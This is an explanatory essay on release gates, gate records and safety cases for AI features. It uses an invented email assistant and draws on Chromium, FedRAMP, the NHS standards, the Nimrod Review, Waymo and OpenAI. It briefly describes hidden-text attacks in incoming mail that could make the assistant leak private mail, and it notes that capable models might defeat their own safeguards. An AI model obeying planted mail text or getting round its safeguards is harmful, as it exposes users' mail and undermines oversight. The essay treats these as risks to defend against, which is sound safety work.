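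Chromium treats outside advisers differently. Developers usually have to give the Technical Architecture Group, which reviews designs for the web standards body W3C, at least a month to comment, but they can go ahead if it doesn't. This is reasonable because the group only advises. A gate record should therefore distinguish required reviewers from advisers before anyone sends review requests.

Chromium keeps its approvals in a tracker called ChromeStatus. Stenback (2023), in *[ChromesStatus] Launching streamlined intent process*, announced separate gates for privacy, security, enterprise customers, debugging, testing and the API owners. Each review team sets its own gate's value. ChromeStatus' *Reviewer Tasks* (2023) describes how the tracker logs every value and comment, notifies the people involved and marks overdue reviews with a red clock. The tracker calculates a gate's state from the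 reviewers' votes. In a version of its code from *Make pending review and recent review queries use Gate.state*, only "approved" and "denied" count as resolved, so a gate without an answer stays open.

The API owners check the other gates before they approve, according to *Overview of Review Gates* (2023), a page from the project's wiki. So the security team's approval can't substitute for the privacy team's, as it could if the whole feature had a single checkbox.

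The tracker also allows some self-certification. *Adding an "Adoption" Gate to ChromeStatus Shipping Stages* (Robbins, 2026) introduced a gate for documentation and release notes that developers can clear themselves if they meet four conditions, such as having an up-to-date summary of the feature. Otherwise, the request goes to a review team. Meta's automated reviews also relied on product teams to check their own work, but Chromium's conditions are easy for anyone to verify, and a mistake would leave readers with a poor release note. The email company could let its product manager self-certify the help pages, but not the fix for F3.

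Chromium's gates were built for browser features, which mostly behave the same way each time, so the email company would have to add failure rates and test sizes to the record.

### A dispute over whether reviews took place

Without a reliable record, people can disagree about whether a review happened. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft reported in a 2023 description of its safety policies that the companies had used these reviews for several models, including GPT-4.

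*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In Hagey's account, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

The other account comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré doesn't name the model.

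OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati and other former insiders to attack Altman's credibility. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about the reviews.

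Neither account establishes that Altman meant to mislead anyone. He may have misunderstood the lawyers, for example. A gate record would have made both questions easy to answer. The committee would have set a separate entry for each of the three enhancements, and the lawyers would have entered the exemption themselves, with a reason.

A decision that no review is needed should therefore be recorded, and not by the person who wants to ship. In Chromium's tracker, developers can request that a gate be marked "not applicable", but the request alone doesn't clear the gate. At the email company, the safety lead or the security lead would decide whether a review is needed.

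### The gate record for the email assistant's beta

The completed record for the invented assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Email assistant |
| Stage | Private beta for at most 500 invited adults, May 4 to June 14 |
| State | Approved with conditions on April 30 by the chief operating officer |
| Versions | Supplier's model dated February 10, hidden instructions 14, filters 6 |
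| Powers | Summarise, draft and delete. Sending is off |
| Criteria | Fixed on March 16, before testing |
| Test set | 300 new hidden-text attacks: no leaks, upper bound 1%. 300 messages expressing suicidal intent: no failures, upper bound 1%. Every run counted |
| F1 (S1) | Closed only while sending is off |
| F2 (S2) | Open at 1 in 400, contained by conditions 2 and 3 |
| F3 (S1) | Fixed for direct messages |
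| F4 (S3) | Open. Lowered from S2 when the team added source sentences |
| F5 (S3) | Open at 6% in Spanish, against 2% in English |
| F6 (S4) | Open. The prompt contains no secrets |
| Outside security engineer | Attests: "In four days I found no way for mail to leave an account while sending was off." Did not examine sending |
| Two suicide-prevention specialists | Attest: "The assistant offered help in all 80 direct messages we tried." Tried no indirect messages |
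| Conditions | 1. Sending stays off. 2. The company keeps deleted mail until July 14. 3. Every user gets a weekly list of deletions |
| Owner | Safety lead |
| Expiry | End of June 14, or earlier if a listed change voids the approval |

The reviewers' entries quote the reviewers directly and state the limits of their work. An entry that said only "Reviewed by suicide-prevention specialists" would have sounded more reassuring but been less useful, because it would not have shown anyone preparing the public launch that messages that only hint at suicide were still untested. The specialist later found the assistant's two bad replies in response to such messages.

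F1 is "closed only while sending is off" because turning off sending stops the assistant from leaking mail but doesn't make the model better at resisting hidden text. If the record marked F1 as fixed, an engineer might turn sending back on without realizing that this would reopen the leak.

The owner keeps the record current and has to act when a condition fails. The safety lead suits this job better than the product manager, who would have to report a problem that could end her own beta. When an entry changes, the owner adds a new line and keeps the old one, so later readers can see what the company knew on April 30.

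### How FedRAMP tracks open weaknesses

Someone also needs to keep checking open findings after approval. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, has long experience with this. Outside assessors examine each service. Under the older rules, the provider also kept a "plan of action and milestones" listing each known weakness, its planned fix and its due date.

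FedRAMP is replacing that system. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on June 24, retire those plans, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. The rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, although some parts have their own dates. Providers must adopt the new rules on vulnerabilities by December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to keep looking for weaknesses by suitable means, such as scans, penetration tests, bug bounties and supplier monitoring. The requirement covers providers with any type of FedRAMP certification, whether they follow the older Rev5 route or its replacement, 20x. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the first 20x application routes open in August 2026, and Rev5 continues during the transition.

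A notice from FedRAMP (2026) ties the December date to a directive that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued on June 10. The directive prioritizes fixes by whether the flaw is exposed to the public, whether attackers already exploit it, whether they can automate the attack, and what technical damage it does. At least the first two can change overnight while the flaw stays the same. If somebody posted a working attack on the email assistant, F1 would still be S1, but the company would have hours to respond instead of weeks. A due date set at approval can't allow for this, so the owner should review the dates whenever such facts change.

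FedRAMP published a summary, before the rules were final, that described a move from monthly submissions to shared reports every three months. Assessors would also verify processes and outcomes instead of mostly reviewing static documents. The second change is an improvement, because a list of weaknesses doesn't show that anyone is fixing them. Three months between reports may suit an established cloud service but would be too long for the email company, whose beta lasts six weeks.

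The new rules also rename FedRAMP's "authorization" a "certification", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). People had confused the old term with the "Authorization to Operate", a separate approval from the agency that uses the service. The email company should likewise reserve "attested" for its reviewers and "approved" for its chief operating officer.

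### Changes that reopen a gate

An approval covers the version, powers, audience and size in the record. When one of these changes, some of the evidence no longer applies:

| Change | Why the approval lapses | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a new dated version | Every failure rate may differ | All tests |
| New hidden instructions or filters | The model may respond differently to the same message | All S1 and S2 tests |
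| New tool or power | An attack can achieve more | The grades, the design review and the attacks, with every power on |
| New audience | The same reply may do more harm, or fail more often | The grades, and tests with that group's messages |
| Larger scale | The failure rates still hold, but the number of people harmed grows | The estimate of expected harm and the check against the next stage's criteria |

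Software projects differ in what happens to earlier reviews when the work changes. In code reviews at OpenStack, an open-source cloud project, a new version of the code cancels all earlier votes except a −2, which blocks the code until the reviewer who cast it removes it. NetBox Labs' *Reviews* describes a milder rule in network management software, which keeps old reviews but marks them as stale.

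Chromium leaves more to judgement. Both an experiment and a full release need privacy and security reviews, but the team can reuse the first approval if nothing relevant to privacy or security has changed. *Overview of Review Gates* doesn't specify who decides what is relevant. If the developers decide, they have an incentive to consider a change irrelevant, because they can then skip a second review.

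OpenStack's rule is the best starting point for the email company because approvals lapse when the product changes, while objections remain in force. The rule can let one absent reviewer hold up a release indefinitely, but the email company's chief operating officer can prevent this by lifting the halt in writing.

Repeating every test after each small edit would be expensive, and engineers would soon start saving up or hiding their edits. The company can agree on some changes in advance, as medical-device makers do with regulators. For example, engineers might reword the hidden instructions without a new decision from the chief operating officer if the new version passes the S1 and S2 tests. The record would still show each version and its test results.

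An approval should also expire after a set time, even if nothing has changed. Chromium limits a first experiment to six "milestones", the numbered versions of Chrome. Each extension lasts at most three more, and to get one the developers have to show substantial progress on the specification, outside review and tests. The email company could set a similar limit on its beta and require a team asking for more time to report what it has learned.

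### Live signals, staged rollout and the off switch

Some failures appear only after release, when no change has prompted a new review. Chromium warns developers that its security reviews won't catch every bug and that they remain responsible for their code afterwards. The email company lists in advance the signals that suspend the assistant, or the power involved:

- one confirmed leak of private mail
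- a credible report that a reply contributed to serious harm
- a weekly count of wrong deletions that reaches a fixed threshold
- a marked change in the results of a small batch of tests that runs every day, which could mean that the supplier has altered the model
- a breakdown in monitoring, because nobody would then see the other signals

The threshold for deletions takes some arithmetic. With 500 users, five tidy-up requests each per week and F2's rate of 1 in 400, the company should expect 6.25 wrong deletions a week. If they occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

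| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm during the six-week beta | Chance of an alarm in any week if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a week | 48% | 80% |
| 13 a week | 7% | 48% |

With a threshold of 13, the team would have a 73% chance of noticing a doubled rate within two weeks. That is acceptable in a beta where the team can restore every thread, and a threshold of 10 would probably interrupt the beta unnecessarily about half the time. Both calculations assume that users report every wrong deletion. If only half do, the threshold has to be lower.

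After the beta, the company can move to 2 million users in steps. Suppose F2's rate after the fix is 1 in 10,000, which meets the launch criterion. Five hundred users would together lose about one thread a month, or two or three a week if the true rate were ten times worse. Among 20,000 users, the expected rate would produce 10 lost threads a week and the worse rate 100, a difference the team would notice in a day or two.

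A staged rollout helps much less with the S1 findings. On the earlier assumptions, 20,000 users would draft about two messages a week expressing suicidal intent, and an attacker who has found a way to trigger F1 may wait until everyone has the feature. The first step of the rollout therefore has to meet the full launch criteria. Chromium applies the same principle to Chrome's stable version, the one most people use. An experiment on 1% of those users needs one API owner's approval and an explanation, and a larger one needs three approvals. A gradual release to everyone goes through the normal shipping process because it isn't an experiment.

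Suspending a feature requires a working off switch. Chromium's developers put new code behind a flag, a setting that lets them withdraw it quickly, and Chromium has guidelines for server-controlled "kill switches". When a change could break large customers' systems, Chromium requires a temporary policy setting that lets those customers restore the old behaviour, for three milestones after a minor change or a year after a highly disruptive one. The email company could give its business customers a similar setting, without the time limit.

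Speed matters most after the public launch. If F2 returned at its old rate with 2 million users, the assistant would delete about 150 wrong threads an hour, or about 3,600 during a rollback that took 24 hours, as GPT-4o's did. With a rented model, the company may be unable to go back to an earlier version because the supplier may have retired it, so the company needs to be able to switch the assistant off altogether.

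Engineers should test the switch on the live service during the beta, when it will affect only 500 people. They time how long the switch takes to work on every server, and check that it also stops tidy-ups already under way and that ordinary email still works. They enter the date and the measured time in the gate record, and repeat the test whenever the assistant gains a new ability, since a switch built for drafts and deletions may not stop a message that the assistant has already queued to send.

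## Safety cases in health software, defence and self-driving cars

The email company's gate record lists the failures its testers found and what the company did about each, but it doesn't have to include an explanation of why the rest of the assistant is safe. Several older industries require that explanation and call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting.

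Britain has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965. It extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after explosions and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Regulators had traditionally written specific rules after each accident, and the rules lagged behind the technology. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to explain why its precautions are good enough, and the regulator can challenge the explanation.

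### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system's safety. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, inspections or records from use. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which guides operators of British military aircraft, takes this structure from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Kelly warns that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that even a large amount of evidence is unexplained if no argument connects it to the claim. He also holds that nobody can argue that a system is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

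For the invented email assistant, the main claim might be: "The assistant is safe enough for 500 invited adults to use from May 4 to June 14, with sending switched off." Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden text in incoming mail will not expose private mail | The assistant cannot send, and testers found no other way out | 300 new attacks without a leak, and a security engineer's four-day search | Yes, while sending is off |
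| 2. Users can recover any thread the assistant wrongly deletes | The company keeps deleted mail until July 14 and sends weekly lists of deletions | Storage settings and a trial recovery | Yes |
| 3. The assistant offers help whenever a message expresses suicidal intent | It did so in every test | 300 test messages, and 80 more from two specialists | No |
| 4. Staff can stop a failure that nobody foresaw | Someone on duty can switch the assistant off | A timed test of the switch on staff accounts | Yes, once somebody notices the failure |

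No test failed, but Claim 3 still fails because it covers every message that expresses suicidal intent, and the test messages all expressed it openly. No argument shows that the results extend to messages that only hint at suicide. The company approved the beta on April 30 despite this gap because its blocking criteria applied to recorded failures, and nobody had recorded a failure involving an indirect message.

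The team could repair the claim by testing indirect messages, or narrow it by switching off drafting. Doing neither would be too risky, even though the product manager might argue that such messages will be rare, because a failure could lead to a death and two specialists could test 150 messages in a few days. On the earlier assumptions, the beta would produce 0.3 messages expressing suicidal intent on average. If a quarter of them were indirect and the assistant mishandled every one, the chance of at least one failure would be about 7%.

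A list of blocking findings shows the decider only the problems the team knows about. An empty list may mean that the feature is safe, or that nobody looked in the right place. Whoever writes a safety case has to show why the search was good enough. The Military Aviation Authority compares the writer to a defence lawyer addressing a jury, except that the system is not presumed innocent.

But a persuasive argument can be wrong, and a leak that testers have seen outweighs any argument that leaks are impossible. The email company should therefore let the list block a release whatever its safety case concludes. It should also avoid a mistake that Kelly describes, which is to claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and offer a list of those hazards as proof. This claim doesn't cover the hazards that nobody identified, which the case most needs to address.

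### England's standard for health software

Suppliers of health software in England write safety cases under the standard DCB0129. A companion standard, DCB0160, covers the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use the software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a supplier must manage clinical risk from design to delivery, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer.

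The main working document is the hazard log. A hazard is anything about the product that could harm a patient, so the supplier logs it before it has hurt anyone or even appeared in a test. *Clinical Safety*, a guide for clinicians who write software, explains that each entry needs a severity, a likelihood, the mitigations and the residual risk. An entry for an invented tool that writes up medical appointments might look like this:

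| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible harm | A doctor later prescribes the drug, and the patient has a fatal reaction |
| Severity | Very high |
| Likelihood before mitigation | Medium |
| Mitigation | The tool lists allergies separately, and the clinician checks the list before saving the note |
| Likelihood after mitigation | Low |
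| Residual risk | A clinician in a hurry may save the note without reading it |

The supplier looks up each pair of severity and likelihood in a matrix, which gives a single risk rating. This rating has the same drawback as other combined grades, but the log keeps both judgements next to it, so a reviewer can still see each one. In the invented entry, the reviewer should question the low likelihood most closely, because it depends on clinicians reading the list, and they may read less carefully as the tool improves and they find fewer mistakes.

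The supplier then summarises its argument in a clinical safety case report, which covers the system, its intended use, the hazards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The clinical safety officer signs off the report. Medilink's *So… Why Do I Need a Clinical Safety Officer?* explains that the officer must be a registered healthcare professional with relevant experience and training in clinical risk, and that the role is not meant to be nominal or performed after the fact.

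This requirement means that the person who signs off can imagine what a wrong answer would do to a patient. The email company had to bring in suicide-prevention specialists to get the same kind of judgement for F3. But the supplier chooses its own safety officer, so the sign-off is not external review. The officer has some protection against pressure to approve, because a registered clinician answers to a professional regulator as well as an employer.

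#### Current status and AI note-taking tools

The two standards date from 2009, and the current version of DCB0129, 4.2, from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" it, meaning they must consider it but can depart from it for a good reason. Parliament has since created powers to make information standards binding on health bodies, from July 2025, and on IT suppliers, from February 2026. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers, but the 2018 version still carries the weaker duty. Separately, NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026) makes clinical risk management mandatory for suppliers.

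A consultation on revising both standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to the directory entry for NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). NHS England had earlier held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and identified AI as a gap. They also thought the current compliance checks were insufficient. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately cover AI, including the "ambient voice" tools that listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note.

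A supplier of an ambient voice tool has to check whether it is a medical device. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published guidance on this in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Tools intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions count as devices, as NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms. Some lower-risk tools do not, according to the trade magazine National Health Executive.

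DCB0129 applies in either case. The law firm Bird & Bird's article *Ambient scribing in the NHS* adds that the organisation buying the tool must complete its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan under DCB0160, and check that the supplier has met DCB0129. This division of work would suit AI products generally, because a model's supplier knows how it behaves in tests but not what the company deploying it will use it for, such as deleting people's mail.

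Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, launched an investigation into these tools as the new guidance came out. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027, which would help a small surgery that has never written either. But the Military Aviation Authority deliberately provides no template, because people can fill one in with very little thought. A surgery that copies an example should at least add the hazards that its own staff have seen.

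### The Nimrod Review

A bad safety case can be more dangerous than none, because people stop looking for the danger. On September 2, 2006, the British patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who investigated the causes, concluded in the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. A training company reprinted the summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

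Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, run back into the aircraft and reached a very hot air duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, it was at least as likely as not that no part had failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were working as designed. The safety case was meant to find dangers like this one, which came from the way sound parts were arranged and would not have shown up in a list of known faults.

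The defence company BAE Systems prepared the first two phases of the case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third in 2005. A technology company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. They made mistakes that the crews and mechanics could have corrected:

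| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the area | No such system existed there |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in routine use throughout the flight |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational Nimrods had about one such leak a fortnight |

BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The fire hazard from the hot duct was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately concealed the scale of this unfinished work at handover meetings, and that the ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. The team later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

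#### What went wrong with the outside sign-off

Three organisations had nominally checked the case, but they all believed the aircraft was safe, and each relied on work that another had supposedly done. If three independent reviewers each miss one serious problem in ten, all three will miss the same problem only once in a thousand. Because these reviewers were not independent, the second and third signatures added very little safety, though they made everyone more confident.

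QinetiQ also never clarified its role, so the ministry could read its signature as approval of the analysis, which QinetiQ had no basis for giving. A reviewer's statement is much harder to misread if it has to include what the reviewer read, what they tested and how many hazards remain open. If QinetiQ had had to write at the Nimrod handover that 40% of the hazards were open and that it had not read the reports, its signature would have been clearly unjustified.

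To check whether its reviewers are reading the draft safety case, the email company could also put a deliberate error in it, such as the wrong date for erasing deleted mail, and correct it after the review. If a reviewer misses the error, the company should ask how closely they read the rest, though they may not have missed a real danger. It should tell reviewers beforehand that it sometimes does this, because a secret test would damage their trust.

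#### The proposed reforms

Haddon-Cave proposed changes in eight areas, from the treatment of old aircraft to procurement and safety culture. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", where ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable". He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write these cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

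In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called safety cases "invaluable" but said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The cases he had seen were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and sat on shelves once complete. Auditors checked that the authors had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was right. He also criticised the diagrams that engineers use to lay out safety arguments, because these start from the goal of proving the system safe and can grow to several yards long.

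An organisation can write its own safety case and still have outsiders review it. Haddon-Cave objected to paying outsiders to do the thinking, but independence was also one of his four main principles. The people who run a system should write the case, because they know how it works in practice, and someone else should then look for flaws in it. The Military Aviation Authority treats writing a case and challenging it as separate skills, and warns that organisations often neglect the second.

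According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. As part of its response, the Ministry of Defence announced the Military Aviation Authority in *MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty* (2009). The new authority provides assurance, but the heads of the armed services still decide whether an aircraft can enter service. In *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, Blackburn quoted the government's explanation of this division and objected that no minister appeared to be directly accountable.

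The new name did not last. The authority's manual still uses "safety case" and defines it in nearly the words that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. He also proposed that the regulator should own the case, but the manual gives ownership to the people responsible for acquiring or operating the aircraft. This is better, because a regulator will find it harder to reject a safety argument that it owns.

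### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers, has published an unusually full account of a release gate for an AI system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how the company decides whether a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle is ready for the road. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the process covers safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new types of vehicle.

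Waymo uses twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo considers |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes explicit checks for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles dangerous situations that other road users cause |
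| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how well the tests cover them |
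| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can catch new dangers and suspend the service |

Some of Waymo's criteria concern how the car drives, and others concern whether staff have done their safety work properly. Waymo judges collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, which is a higher standard than the average motorist. The company predicts collision rates by combining real events with simulations of how they might have turned out. A new criterion starts as background information and enters the formal review only after experts from several departments have examined it.

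#### Three tiers, and targets fixed in advance

Each evaluation method has an owner, a specialist who runs it, proposes targets and reports on each release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation, and the safety board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, so managers cannot choose a target after seeing the result.

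The board can still set an easier target for the next release, and outsiders would not know. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures can be combined into an overall risk, and then on minimum figures. That is a fair reason not to present Waymo's numbers as a standard for everyone, but a weak reason to withhold them. Waymo could publish how often it had loosened a target without revealing the targets themselves. It publishes safety data from its cars after deployment, which lets the public judge the results but not the decision to release.

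#### Approval covers where, how fast and how many miles

The board decides whether and how to deploy a release. It can exclude conditions in which the company is less confident, such as dense fog. It sets a maximum mileage for the whole fleet and divides it among cities, since cities that get rain may get very different amounts. It also approves a plan to introduce the release in phases, so that staff can compare the cars' performance with the predictions before more cars receive it.

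The mileage limit works like the cap on the email company's beta. Suppose a company expects a release to cause one serious collision in 20 million miles, but the true number might be five. With a limit of one million miles, it should expect 0.05 collisions, or 0.25 at the higher rate. The limit gives the company time to find out which rate is right.

#### Overall judgement or a fixed table

Waymo's board judges all twelve criteria together. No criterion formally outranks another, and a single failed measure seldom settles the decision. The email company's table is much more rigid, because one S1 finding blocks both the beta and the launch.

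Waymo has good reasons for using judgement. If each of twelve measures had an independent 5% chance of failing a sound release, a rule that any failure blocks would stop 46% of sound releases (1 − 0.95^12). The measures also overlap, so a poor result on one may make sense only when read alongside another. More fundamentally, any car on a public road could kill someone, so a rule that blocked every release with a possible fatal outcome would rule out all cars, including those with human drivers. Waymo therefore has to compare rates of harm. The email company, by contrast, can switch off sending and still have a useful product.

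A company using the fixed table can better resist pressure to launch. With twelve results and no ranking, a manager who wants to launch can nearly always find some good ones to set against the bad. OpenAI made this kind of overall judgement in April 2025, when it gave good test results and user ratings more weight than its testers' unease about the sycophantic update. Waymo's advance targets make a bad result harder to disguise, but they don't determine what happens next, as a table does. A new employee or an outside reviewer can also check whether the company followed the table.

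Waymo's practice is less flexible than its formal rules suggest. In a footnote, Favarò and colleagues disclose that single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones, but they don't describe the events. If Waymo wrote down in advance which kinds of event would block or restrict a deployment, it would gain much of the table's protection and could still weigh everything else together. The email company can also combine fixed rules with judgement. Its table sets the minimum, and the chief operating officer can refuse a release that meets the table but can't approve one that fails it.

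#### A safety case separate from the decision

Waymo also has a safety case, which argues that the company's safety methods, if staff follow them properly, will identify versions that are safe enough. Its main branches match the twelve criteria, and for each one Waymo has to show that the criterion is reasonable and that the method can measure it. Waymo decides on each release by applying these methods to that version, without the board reading a new safety case each time.

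Certified safety experts who neither designed nor ran the methods lead the team that writes the case. The method owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This addresses one of Haddon-Cave's concerns, because the authors are not defending their own tests. However, they all work for Waymo, and a general argument about methods could miss something specific to one release.

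The separation makes sense for a company that updates the same product repeatedly, since writing a full case for every version would encourage copying. The email company plans only two major releases, with different powers and very different numbers of users, so a short case for each would suit it better.

### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

Developers of the largest AI models are now trying to adopt safety cases too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This puts a gate inside training, long before a product team would normally hold one. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations of models that act against their developers' intentions.

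OpenAI said it was working towards full safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star". It expects to have difficulty matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An engineer arguing that a new aircraft is safe can draw on well-understood physics and long experience with similar parts. A more capable AI model may do things that no earlier model did, including defeating the safeguards that its safety case relies on. Evidence from the previous model therefore supports a claim about the new one only if somebody can explain why the difference between them doesn't matter.

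This is a real obstacle, though the comparison makes the older industries look a little better than they are. The Nimrod had been flying for decades and its safety case was still badly wrong. OpenAI was right to distinguish its present documents from the safety cases it hopes to write, because using the stronger name too early would encourage the false confidence that Haddon-Cave described. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. Outside assessors will need to see the claims that fail as well as those that hold.

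A more modest argument may suit AI better for now. Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from Kelly and John McDermid, also of the University of York, to argue in a safety case that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to identify where more work is needed. A developer that only partly understands its model can still make that argument if it names the risks, shows what controls each one, and stops the training run when a control fails.

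## Staged approval and tolerated defects in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation both approve products with known faults. A cancer drug reaches patients with a printed list of side effects, and an airliner can enter service with recorded software problems still unfixed. Regulators in both industries have had to decide what a maker must show before it exposes more people to the product, and which known defects may remain. Some of their answers would work for the email assistant, but others depend on conditions that an AI feature doesn't meet.

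### How drug trials raise the dose

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers look for a dose that a few dozen people can tolerate. In phase 2, they test the drug in up to a few hundred patients for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a standard treatment or a placebo in several hundred to several thousand patients. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing among 3,000 people who take the drug, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

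Cancer researchers grade side effects on a five-point scale from the US National Cancer Institute. The scale defines the grades separately for more than 800 side effects. For diarrhoea, they are:

| Grade | General meaning | Diarrhoea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | Fewer than 4 extra bowel movements a day |
| 2 | Moderate | 4 to 6 extra a day |
| 3 | Severe | 7 or more extra a day, or a need for hospital care |
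| 4 | Life-threatening | The patient needs urgent treatment |
| 5 | Death | Death |

Two nurses who count the same bowel movements will usually choose the same grade, whereas CVSS users agreed less consistently when they assessed Scope. The email company could write similar count-based definitions for common failures such as wrong deletions.

Before a phase 1 trial begins, the researchers define which side effects count as "dose-limiting". These are usually effects of grade 3 or worse that the drug causes in the first three or four weeks, apart from listed exceptions such as nausea that ordinary medicine controls. The researchers tolerate milder side effects.

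Many trials then follow the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a dose-limiting effect, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial raises the dose only if none of those three has a dose-limiting effect. If two or more patients at the same dose have such an effect, the trial stops raising the dose.

Suppose a dose causes a dose-limiting effect in 20% of patients. It passes straight away if the first three are unharmed, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51.2%. It can also harm exactly one of the first three (38.4%) and none of the next three (51.2%), which adds 19.7%. In total, the dose passes 71% of the time. The same calculation gives the chances for other doses:

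| Patients the dose harms | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Under the rule, a dose that harms half of all patients passes about one time in six. The rule can also stop a trial too early. A trial that must test five increasing doses, each of which harms 10% of patients, has a 39% chance of stopping at one of them.

The rule limits harm, because at most six people receive a dose before the researchers decide whether to go higher. It is also simple enough to apply without a statistician, which helps explain its long popularity. But it has no target for how much harm is acceptable, and each decision ignores what happened at the other doses.

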